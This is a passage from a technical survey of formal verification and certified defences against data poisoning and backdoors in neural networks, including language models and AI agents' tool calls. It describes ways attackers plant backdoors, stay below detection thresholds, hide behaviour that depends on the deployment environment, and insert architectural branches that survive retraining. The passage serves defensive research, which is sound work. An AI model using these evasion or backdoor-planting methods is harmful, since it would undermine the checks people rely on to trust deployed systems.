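Certified accuracies in different rows are not directly comparable because the attacks differ so much. Total training time varies less than the number of models, because a model trains much faster on a small bag or part than on the whole dataset.

### Bounding every model that poisoned data could produce

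*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and Baader, 2024) presents a certified training method that does not use voting. It bounds the weights that training could reach with any permitted poisoned dataset, by applying the idea of bound propagation to the steps of training as well as the layers of the network.

For example, suppose a weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and each batch contains ten examples. Training clips each example's gradient, which determines the direction and size of the update, to between −1 and 1. If the clipped gradients average 0.2 over the clean batch, the weight moves to 0.98. An attacker who alters one example can change its gradient by at most 2, and so change the average by at most 0.2. The average then lies between 0 and 0.4, and the new weight between 0.96 and 1.

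At the next step, the gradients depend on a weight known only to lie in this range, so the range usually widens. After the last step, bound propagation computes the possible class scores using the full range of every weight. If the correct class always has the highest score, no permitted poisoning could have changed the prediction. To cover a backdoor attack, the calculation also lets the test input vary.

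Sosnin and colleagues apply this to any gradient-based learning algorithm without changing the model or the training procedure. Their bounds cover changes of limited or unlimited size to features and labels, and also give an upper limit on a backdoor's success rate. The method produces one ordinary model instead of an ensemble, and its guarantee doesn't rely on sampling. However, the bounds are loose because the method treats each training step separately, which allows combinations of weights that no single poisoned dataset could produce. This excess can build up over thousands of steps.

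*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) places this approach in a wider framework that also covers differential privacy and unlearning, the removal of training examples from a model after training. According to the paper, related work that uses intervals and mixed-integer programming considers attackers who can change every training example, but only slightly. The framework also includes attackers who can change a few examples without limit, which is closer to how backdoors are usually planted.

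*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes the looseness. It describes its method as the first general framework for certifying standard, unmodified training to be both sound and complete. The method probably scales less well, because an exact method has to represent every training step and its possible cases.

*RPP* (2026) offers certified detection of poisoned training examples, so that a developer can remove them, and describes this as new for backdoor attacks. Such detection complements the certificates above, which limit the damage without identifying the poisoned examples.

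Most of this research concerns classifiers that output a single class, but *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends it to models that write text one token at a time. It defines two certificates. The stability certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker must corrupt to change any token in a response. The validity certificate gives the number needed to produce a specific harmful output, such as a different but valid instruction to a software tool.

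The researchers certified the validity of an AI agent's tool calls with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. In another setting, they certified validity over stretches of at least 20 tokens in more than 90% of cases against nine poisoned examples. Validity is easier to certify than stability because the attacker has to produce one particular output rather than just change the output. A validity certificate therefore leaves open whether the same poisoning could make the agent produce some other wrong output.

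## Blocking or removing a backdoor after training

A user who doesn't control the training can still filter incoming inputs or change the trained network's weights. A third approach leaves the network unchanged and computes each answer from the network's outputs on other, randomly chosen inputs.

### Flagging inputs with neuron rules

*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses neuron rules like Prophecy's to catch triggered images while the network is in use. The user needs correctly labelled test images, some of which carry the trigger, but doesn't have to know which ones or what the target class is. Before deployment, AntidoteRT derives the rules by training a decision tree on neuron values from the last hidden layer. Unlike Prophecy's tree, this one predicts both the class the network gave an image and whether that class was right, for example "28, right" or "28, wrong". The "wrong"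 rule that fits the most images reveals the target class, because a backdoored network makes few mistakes on clean images. AntidoteRT keeps all the "wrong" rules for that class.

Any new input that fits one of these rules is suspect. Suppose that in the example network the right answer is A exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, so x3 should not matter, but an attacker has planted x3 = 1 as a trigger. The second hidden unit outputs 0 on the clean data and 0.5 on triggered inputs. The tree might then contain the rule that A is wrong when the first unit outputs at most 0.5 and the second outputs more than 0.25. The input (0,0,1) fits this rule.

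To correct a flagged image, AntidoteRT hides the trigger and runs the network again. It locates the trigger with GradCAM++, a tool that estimates how much each part of an image influenced the output. AntidoteRT averages these estimates over the test images that fit the rule and subtracts the average for correctly classified images. It then sets to zero the few percent of pixels with the largest difference. In the example, this would set x3 to zero, and the network would correctly output B at (0,0,0).

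Usman and colleagues tested this on three convolutional networks with a white square as the trigger. For digits, the analysis used 5,000 clean images and either 25% (1,250) or 1% (50) of the available triggered images.

| Images | Triggered images used | Detected | Classified correctly after masking | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 25% | 86.5% | 85.8% | 0.9% |
| Digits | 1% | 54.2% | 31.0% | 0.6% |
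| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25% | 83.1% | 62.3% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 75.8% | 47.8% | 1.5% |
| Traffic signs | 25% | 95.4% | 93.5% | 0.5% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 91.8% | 70.6% | 0.3% |

With AntidoteRT, accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of the original, and the check added about 0.07 seconds per image. Neural Cleanse corrected more of the triggered digits (90.9%), but it chose the wrong target class for CIFAR-10 and detected none of the triggered traffic signs. STRIP, which flags an input if the output hardly varies when the input changes, detected more of the CIFAR-10 triggers (89.1%) but also none of the triggered traffic signs. Unlike AntidoteRT, neither tool needs triggered examples, so the comparison favours AntidoteRT.

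### What a verifier can add to the rules

AntidoteRT derives its rules from data and uses them without proving them. Usman and colleagues note that a verifier such as Marabou could prove them. A proof would show only what the network outputs when a rule holds. In the example, whenever the second unit outputs more than 0.25, the margin is above 2·0.25 − 0.5 = 0, so the output is provably A. No verifier can prove that A is wrong, because the correct answer does not depend on the network. The proof also doesn't show that every triggered input satisfies the rule.

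In the correction step, if the masked pixels include the whole trigger, the second run receives the same image whether or not the trigger was there, so the trigger cannot affect the result. This follows without any query. Only experiments can show how often the mask covers the trigger and how often the network recognises what is left of the image.

An attacker who knows the rule can try to stay below its thresholds. At (0.7, 0.7, 0) the example network correctly outputs B, with a margin of −0.1. Raising x3 to 0.6 adds 0.2 to the margin and changes the output to A, but the second unit outputs only 0.1, so the rule does not flag the input. An attacker who controls training can also make triggered images produce nearly the same neuron values as genuine images of the target class, so that no rule on that layer could separate them. The attacker can also avoid using the trigger until the user has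 finished collecting test images.

Masking works poorly when the trigger differs from image to image. Usman and colleagues tested an attack called DFST, which uses a generative model to give each photograph the look of a sunset. The rules still detected 88% of the triggered images, but masking corrected fewer than 5%. A second set of rules, which predicts the correct class directly from the neuron values, raised this to about 20%, roughly twice the rate of random guessing among ten classes. For attacks like this, rejecting flagged inputs would be better than correcting them.

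### Repairing the weights

Provable repair changes a network's weights so that a stated property holds on given inputs. This is simplest when only the last layer may change. The values entering the last layer are then fixed for each input, so each class score is a linear function of the weight changes. Requiring the correct class to score higher than every other class gives a list of linear inequalities. A linear program can find the smallest total change that satisfies them for all the given inputs, or prove that no change does.

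Suppose the repair to the example network may change only w, the weight of the second hidden unit in the margin. Currently, w = 2. The user wants output B at the triggered input (0,0,1), where the margin is 0.5w − 0.5. This requires w ≤ 1, so the smallest repair lowers w by 1. The output at (1,1,0) remains A because the second unit is off there.

The repaired network still has a backdoor. At (0.7, 0.7, 1) its margin is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the trigger still changes B to A. To cover a whole region, a user can alternate between the linear program and a verifier. Let the property be that the output is B whenever x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, whatever x3 is:

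1. With w = 1, the verifier returns (0.7, 0.7, 1) as a counterexample. Adding it to the list gives 0.4 + 0.5w − 0.5 ≤ 0, so w ≤ 0.2.
2. With w = 0.2, the verifier returns (0.75, 0.75, 1), where the margin is 0.1. Adding this gives w ≤ 0.
3. With w = 0, the margin is the first unit's output minus 0.5, which is never positive in this region. The verifier returns "proved".

The final repair lowers the weight by 2 instead of 1 and removes the trigger completely. It doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data here, because the second unit was inactive on all of that data. In a real network, the same weights are usually used for clean images too, so changing them can reduce accuracy. The loop may also need many rounds, each with a full verification query.

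### Repair of poisoned networks with an SMT solver

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) applies constraint solving to poisoned networks, using the SMT solver z3 on lists of images rather than regions. It first picks out the weights that carry larger values on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. It then adds an unknown change to each of these weights and uses z3 to find small changes that satisfy the constraints.

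For the last layer, the constraints are the inequalities described above. A change to a hidden layer passes through further ReLUs, which would make the constraints harder to solve. NNrepair therefore requires only that the layer's neurons match the on/off pattern typical of the right class. In a small example from the paper, a neuron that should be off receives 0.875 + 2.75δ on a misclassified input, where δ is the change to one weight. A δ of about −0.32 or lower switches the neuron off. The solver chose −0.4, which corrected that input's classification and left those of four other inputs unchanged.

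Solving for all classes together is difficult, so NNrepair computes a separate repair, called an expert, for each class and then combines the experts. For last-layer repair, each expert used five misclassified and five correctly classified images, sometimes with up to 100 extra clean ones, and could change five weights. With larger numbers, z3 often found no solution. The table shows the best result for each type of repair.

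| Network | Layer repaired | Accuracy on triggered images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | last | 10.4% → 55.9% | 98.6% → 95.5% |
| Digits | hidden | 10.4% → 12.2% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | last | 15.9% → 19.7% | 72.3% → 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | hidden | 15.9% → 16.7% | 72.3% → 72.3% |

Last-layer repair helped substantially on digits, but the repaired network still misclassified 44% of triggered images. The other three repairs had very little effect. Adding more clean images to the constraints preserved more accuracy on clean images but weakened the repair.

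The solver's guarantee covers only the images used in the repair, and for a last-layer repair it applies to each expert separately. Combining the experts can break it, because the constraints for each class treat the other classes' scores as fixed at their old values. For a hidden-layer repair, z3 guarantees the on/off pattern, but the link between that pattern and the right class is only a regularity in the data. A user who wants a proof about the final network therefore has to run a verifier on it.

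### Why repair needs a description of the trigger

To write the constraints, a user has to specify which inputs the network gets wrong and their correct outputs. Usman and colleagues took their misclassified images from the poisoned part of the training data. A user without such examples could use a verifier to search for a trigger, but the patches that Sun and colleagues found with VPN can differ from the planted trigger in pixel values and position. Repairing the network against such a patch may leave the planted trigger working.

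The alternative is a property that covers every trigger of a given kind, for example that no change to any 3 × 3 square alters the class of certain images. This is sound without knowledge of the actual trigger, but checking it requires the kind of large queries that limit trigger verification. Clean networks can also fail the property, so enforcing it may change a network unnecessarily.

An attacker who expects a repair can plant several triggers, so that fixing the one the user knows about leaves the others in place. The attacker can also hinder a repair by making triggered images resemble genuine ones inside the network. If two images produce identical values at some layer, no change to the weights after that layer can give them different outputs.

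### Correcting answers without looking for the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that doesn't look for the backdoor and so needs no description of it. The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can draw a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, which cancels u.

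Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of failing, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

For a neural network, this requires the true function to have a structure that connects its value at one input to its values at others. The simplest case in the paper is a function that is linear up to a constant:

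h(x) = c + a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 + … + a_n·x_n.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the true labels lie within δ/(20n) of such a function for at least 99% of inputs, where δ is the error the user will accept. The inputs must also be spread uniformly over a convex region, such as a ball. The second is that the received network f is also within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs. The user can check the second assumption on random labelled examples but must take the first on trust. The first concerns the data, which the attacker does not control.

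To answer a query at an input x\*, which may contain a trigger, the defender does the following:

1. Draw a random input x from the region.
2. Draw a second input x′ on the line that starts at x\* and passes through x. Let r and r′ be the distances of x and x′ from x\*.
3. Extend the straight line through the two outputs back to x\*, which gives the estimate (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′).
4. Discard the pair if r and r′ are too close together. Repeat with new pairs and return the median estimate.

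For example, let h(x) = 1 + 2·x_1 + 3·x_2 and suppose the attacker has set f(0,0) to 100. If the defender draws (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), the network outputs 2.4 and 3.8. The second point is twice as far from (0,0) as the first, so the defender computes 2·2.4 − 3.8 = 1, the correct value, without using the network's output at (0,0).

The addition trick does not carry over directly to a bounded region, because x\* − u might lie outside it or among inputs the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues draw x′ from the line at a random distance r from x\*, with probability density proportional to r^(n−1) in n dimensions. They prove that x′, taken by itself, is then a uniformly random input, just like x. Drawing x′ evenly along the line would put it near x\* far too often, because only a share r^n of a ball of radius 1 lies within distance r of the centre.

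### What the guarantee covers

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for every x\*, the answer lies within δ of h(x\*), except with a probability that becomes negligible as the number of pairs grows. The defender keeps at least one pair in eight, so even if all the inaccurate inputs fall among those, they affect at most 32% of the pairs kept. More than half of the estimates are therefore good, which ensures that their median is good too. The method needs no labelled data beyond the accuracy check, and the number of pairs does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as n grows.

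The cryptographic limit on detection does not apply here, because the method does not need to detect whether a network has a backdoor. It returns nearly the same answer for a backdoored network as for one without a backdoor. It relies only on the network's average accuracy, which an attacker must preserve for the user to accept the network.

Knowing the method does not help the attacker much, because the defender draws the random points after receiving the network. The main difference from randomized smoothing is that smoothing queries inputs close to x\*, and an attacker can corrupt a whole neighbourhood of x\* with almost no effect on average accuracy. The argument assumes that the network is a fixed function, as a downloaded file is. A supplier who hosts the network could record the queries and adapt its responses to their pattern.

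The attacker still has full control within the error limit δ, which matters if a decision depends on whether the answer passes a threshold. An improved version needs some labelled data but removes any systematic bias, provided the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious.

The required accuracy is the bigger obstacle. In many dimensions, random points lie far from x\* and at similar distances from it, so extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor that grows with n. For an input with 784 features, the size of a digit image, the network's error must be 15,680 times smaller than δ. Ignoring constants, the improved version only about halves the magnification for 1,000 features.

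### Functions with more structure than a line

The same method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line. The error then grows by a factor on the order of (n·d²)^d. For quadratic functions of 100 features, this is about 160,000, ignoring constant factors.

For functions of yes/no features, Goldwasser and colleagues produce a complete clean model instead of clean answers one at a time. When the features are written as +1 and −1, any such function is a weighted sum of products of features. If every nonzero weight in the true function is large enough, a known algorithm can find the products with nonzero weights by querying the received network. The defender then estimates those weights from fresh labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate network leads to the same list of products, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

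The method works for shallow decision trees, where it is faster than the best known way of learning from random examples. But the received network must again be extremely accurate. For trees of depth 7 over 128 features, the theorem requires it to be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million.

None of these results applies to the image classifiers in the earlier sections, because photographs are not spread uniformly over a convex region and nobody has shown that their labels follow a low-degree polynomial or a short sum of products. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some structure is necessary. If the true labels follow no pattern, querying the received network helps the defender essentially no more than having the same number of labelled examples, so removing the backdoor takes as much data as training a new model. They describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether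 a defender could do better by also reading the network's weights.

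## From a proved model to a deployed system

A proof about a neural network applies to a mathematical function, but a deployed system runs a program on particular hardware. For example, the developers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of a prototype of these networks.

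### A collision-avoidance rule as a query

Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

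One rule is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. If X is the set of inputs that describe this situation and s_j(x) is the score of advisory j, the rule requires that

s_COC(x) > the minimum of s_j(x) over the other four advisories, for every x in X.

This is a verification query with X as the input set and the inequality as the property. The solver searches X for an input at which s_COC(x) is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. This condition consists of four linear inequalities on the outputs, so a single search determines whether a network satisfies the rule.

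The table shows seven of the ten properties. Times are totals over all the networks that finished.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (two versions) | never "clear of conflict" | proved on all 42 networks, for each version | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower | COC score below a set threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
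| Similar to the row above | COC never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | proved on one network | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | never a strong turn | timed out on one network | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | COC or "weak left" | counterexample on one network | 11.1 hours |

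A counterexample can mean that the rule is wrong. The developers judged the 35 counterexamples in the third row acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault, as the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

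Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries. But these proofs cover one piece of advice at a time and don't show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. To show that, Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion.

### What explanations and trigger checks add

The counterexample in the last row gives an engineer five numbers and a wrong advisory. A sufficient explanation would show which of those numbers force the advisory. If distance and angle alone force it, the fault occurs at every combination of speeds and heading in the perturbation domain, not just at one point. The deletion algorithm needs only five rounds of queries, one per input.

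Explanations can also expose a correct output reached for the wrong reason. Suppose the network correctly advises "strong right", but the explanation omits the angle to the intruder. If the domain includes intruders on both sides, the network would give the same advice even when the intruder is on the right. An engineer might not have thought to write a rule against this.

A trigger check tests whether any particular value of one or two inputs forces an advisory regardless of the other inputs. No aviation rule states that this must not happen, but the proved rules already exclude some triggers. For example, if no input in X produces "clear of conflict", then no intruder speed that occurs in X can force that advisory on every input. An attacker could still use a trigger that works only outside X, or plant one in just one of the 45 networks, since six of the ten properties each covered only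 a single network.

### Explaining a sequence of decisions

ACAS Xu runs repeatedly, and each advisory affects the inputs at the next step. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* extends sufficient explanations to such sequences. Let a run visit the states s_1, …, s_k, in which the network N chooses the actions a_1, …, a_k. A transition relation T specifies which state can follow which, given the action. The feature sets E_1, …, E_k explain the run if

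N(x_i) = a_i at every step i, for every sequence x_1, …, x_k that T allows and that agrees with s_i on E_i.

Suppose the example network from the first section controls a system in which x3 never changes. A run visits (1,1,1) and then (0,1,1), and the network outputs A both times. Explaining each step separately requires {x3} both times. Holding x3 at 1 in the first step also holds it at 1 in the second, so {x3} at the first step explains the whole run. By the same reasoning, a trigger that stays in view also controls every later action.

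The simplest way to compute such an explanation is to chain k copies of the network and treat them as one large network. This is slow, so the researchers developed two faster methods.

The forward method goes through the steps in order and keeps all later features fixed. If freeing a feature at step i changes any action, it provably changes a_i first. Each query therefore needs only one copy of the network, with the earlier actions entered as constants.

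The backward method finds minimum explanations by looking for contrastive sets at a single step, then checking whether the earlier steps could lead to the altered state. Some of these sets are contrastive on their own, others only when combined with changes at earlier steps, and the method discards those that the transitions rule out. The smallest set that shares at least one element with each remaining set is a minimum explanation, by the hitting-set theorem.

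The researchers tested the methods with the verifier Marabou on a simulated agent that moves around a grid. Each state had eight features, and the 931 runs had up to 14 steps. The time limit was three hours per step, and the averages cover only the runs that finished.

| Method | Explanation sought | Average time | Average features | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | not necessarily minimal | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
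| Chained copies | minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Forward | minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Chained copies | minimum | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Forward | minimum | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Backward | minimum | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

Accounting for the transitions roughly halved the size of a minimal explanation and took no extra time. Puzzlingly, the minimum explanations from chained copies were on average twice as large as those from the backward method, even though each run has only one minimum size. The averages cover different runs, but one would expect chained copies to finish mostly short runs, which should have smaller explanations.

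A second test, on a navigation robot with nine inputs, had similar results. In both tests the guarantee depends on T describing the world correctly. For an aircraft, T would have to cover everything the intruder's pilot might do, and a looser T makes the explanations larger.

### Computer arithmetic and the order of operations

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation.

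Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. With four digits, both orders give 100.8. So the result depends on both the precision and the order of the additions. In practice the order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel processors it can change from one run to the next.

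These differences are harmless when the proved margin is large enough to absorb them. The example network's margin is at least 0.3 for all inputs within 0.1 of (1,1,0), far more than any rounding error in such a small calculation. Decisions close to a boundary are less secure. *No Soundness in the Real World* cites a 2025 study in which changing the order of operations was enough to create adversarial inputs.

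An attacker can make the differences much larger, so that a network's behaviour depends on the environment it runs in. To test whether verifiers detect this, the researchers altered a small convolutional digit classifier in several ways. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed a test only if it certified none of the images as robust.

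| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy test | Order, harder test | Order, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

Every verifier failed at least two of the four tests. The researchers attribute the passes in the harder test to luck, since none of these methods is guaranteed to cover every order. The hardest test is less realistic, because the hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments they ran the network in. They argue that a verifier should still find it, since nobody can easily list the orders that a complex system might use.

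The verifiers' soundness proofs are about the real-valued network, so the failures do not contradict them. For the same reason, running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem.

One countermeasure is to fix the deployment environment completely. If the network always performs the same operations in the same order, and bound propagation follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules, its bounds also hold for the deployed network. However, a new processor, library or batch size can then require a new proof, and fixing the order may make parallel hardware slower. A proof could instead cover every possible order, but the researchers suspect that even finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a strict limit on the rounding error.

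Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their solver measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness, so the ACAS Xu proofs above carry a small risk of error. They propose that the solver output a proof that an independent program can check.

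### Faults in stored weights

A proof also assumes that the weights in memory are the ones the verifier analysed. Radiation can flip a bit in the memory of an aircraft or satellite, and an attacker can flip bits deliberately. Analog chips represent weights as physical quantities, so every weight is slightly inaccurate.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* studies a version of the safety question in which each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval. If W is the set of permitted weights, A the set of inputs and B the set of safe outputs, the network is safe if

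N_θ(x) is in B for every θ in W and every x in A,

where N_θ is the network with weights θ.

This question differs mathematically from ordinary verification. In the example network, the second hidden unit contributes 2·ReLU(x3 − 0.5) to the margin. When the unit is on, this is linear in x3, so linear programming can handle it. If the weight 2 becomes an unknown w, the contribution is w·(x3 − 0.5), a product of two unknowns. With several layers, these products become polynomials of higher degree.

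Wurm proves that finding a fault that leads to a given unsafe output is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which makes it equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, and theorists generally believe it is larger. The result holds even for networks without nonlinear units, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time. Making the weights more accurate does not remove the difficulty, because the proof still holds if the weights' allowed intervals shrink as the network grows.

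A developer therefore cannot simply add the weights as variables to a mixed-integer program, because no polynomial-size encoding would work unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Developers can still use incomplete methods, such as the interval arithmetic that bounds the effects of poisoned training. At (0,0,1), for example, the second unit outputs 0.5. If w lies between 1.9 and 2.1, the margin lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so the output is certainly A. In deep networks, these intervals widen quickly, so many queries will return "unknown".

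The theorem leaves two realistic cases open. One is a network in which every weight appears only once, because the proof uses weights that appear in two places, as the weights of a convolutional filter do. The other is a network with a single faulty weight. The paper dates from late September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof.

The countermeasures in use against bit flips are redundancy and error-correcting codes. They require extra memory and some computation, but once a code has restored a flipped bit, the original proof applies again. They don't help with analog chips, where inaccuracy is a normal property of the device and affects all the weights at once.

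### Backdoors in the architecture

Data poisoning and weight editing put a backdoor in a network's weights. An attacker can also build one into the architecture, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. Retraining changes the weights but not the architecture, so this kind of backdoor can survive it. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of two backdoored networks and retrained them on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the one stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

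Human review is an unreliable safeguard. In a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. The prevalence of such backdoors is less clear. A commercial scanner flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 public models, but that total includes other kinds of unsafe or suspicious content. The architectural findings are best treated as unconfirmed, because the survey describes some of them as "confirmed" in one place and only suspicious in another. According to the survey, no public analysis has shown that the dormant branches can be triggered.

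In principle, a verifier that receives the whole deployed network also analyses the extra branch. However, a proof of local robustness can miss the branch's trigger, as it can with any backdoor. The table lists the main countermeasures that the survey discusses.

| Countermeasure | Benefit | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the deployed network with its original design | quickly finds extra layers and branches | needs a trusted design; can miss logic spread over many layers |
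| Remove the suspicious branch | cut attack success from 100% to 2% in one experiment | can reduce accuracy if normal processing uses the same parts; other branches may remain |
| Monitor the network in use | can catch triggers nobody anticipated | does not remove the backdoor; subtle triggers can evade it |
| Use signed, reproducible builds | ensures that the deployed file matches a trusted one | adds organisational work; does not protect against malicious hardware |

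### Quantisation and compilation

Developers often change a network after testing it. Quantisation stores the weights, and sometimes the neuron values, with fewer bits to save memory and time. The quantised network computes a different function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it.

A proof sometimes still holds after the model is changed for deployment. In the example network near (1,1,0), the first hidden unit outputs at least 0.8, and its weight in the margin is 1. If only that weight changes, to some value w, the margin is at least 0.8w − 0.5, so the proof still holds after any rounding that leaves w above 0.625.

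If there is too little room, the developer can verify the quantised network itself. Its weights are known constants, which avoids the difficulty with uncertain weights, but an exact analysis also has to represent the rounding at every step. Wurm cites a 2026 result that verification in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the property refers to individual bits. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including the trigger problems discussed earlier.

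Quantisation can also break the assumption that an output depends only on its own input. Childress and colleagues report that 269 public models leaked data because a misused quantisation operator shared information between inputs in the same batch, so one user's data could influence another user's result. A robustness proof that varies one input at a time does not cover this. Batch Isolation Checker addresses it by attaching a short, machine-checkable proof to each compilation step.

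Compilation translates a network into instructions for a particular device. A compromised compiler or export tool can add a branch that is not in the source, so a developer may verify a clean network and deploy a backdoored one. The survey lists this kind of mismatch as one reason a formal proof can become invalid.

The most direct countermeasure is to verify the compiled network, if the verifier supports all of its operations. Otherwise, the developer can compare the compiled network with the verified version. The developer must repeat either check for every build, because a compromised tool could reinsert the branch each time.

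### Guarantees for language models

Complete verification works only for very small transformers. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and the transformers in the compact proofs had even fewer. The language models in Kaneko's poisoning experiments had roughly 100,000 times as many.

Apart from the obstacle of size, it is hard to define a perturbation domain in which a language model's output ought to stay the same. A small change in pixel values rarely alters what an image shows, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

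Explanations for language tasks carry weaker guarantees. For example, when the self-explaining networks described earlier replace words with a mask token, the guarantee holds only for that token and not for other replacement words.

Guarantees against poisoning are more promising because some methods treat the model as a black box. For example, the certificates for text generation mentioned earlier covered an AI agent's tool calls with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, but they require control over training.

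Recent attacks show why such limits matter. Childress and colleagues describe an attack on recommender systems built on language models, in which an attacker who poisoned 1% of the data could make the system recommend any item. A defence that uses another language model to spot anomalies removed more than 90% of the poisoned examples on three datasets. Such filtering could in principle bring the remaining poison below a certified limit, although the filtering itself gives no proof. This combination is only a possibility, because the two experiments used different systems.

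Kaneko's method of reconstructing a trigger applies to poisoned data, not to backdoors built directly into a model. The survey describes cryptographic backdoors that latent adversarial training, a leading method for provoking hidden behaviour, could not reliably activate. Scanners such as BAIT, which works backwards from a suspicious output to a possible trigger, can find some backdoors in language models but cannot prove that a model has none.

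### Evidence for regulators

Certification of airborne collision avoidance systems has relied heavily on simulation. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier methods included testing the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were a random sample of real ones and none failed, the failure rate would be below about two in a million, with 95% confidence. This would be strong evidence that the system is reliable in ordinary flights, but not that it is safe against a trigger chosen by an attacker.

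Katz and colleagues argue that simulation is not enough for neural networks, which can behave wrongly between the tested points. A proof cannot replace simulation either, because the ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in a region but only for a single decision, while simulated encounters test the whole sequence of advice and manoeuvres. A safety case for such a network would need both, along with evidence that the aircraft runs the verified file in the verified environment.

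Some regulations outside aviation already require properties that a verifier can check. Wurm notes that rules in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support require monotonicity: a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. For risk factor i, the requirement is

N(x) ≤ N(x′) whenever x′ equals x except for a higher value of feature i.

A verifier can test whether a network is monotone by comparing two copies of it. For ReLU networks, this problem is co-NP-complete, like local robustness. The same is true of the fairness requirement that changing a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the decision. Developers can also choose an architecture that is monotone by construction. This restricts the functions the network can learn, but it removes the need for a separate monotonicity proof after each retraining.
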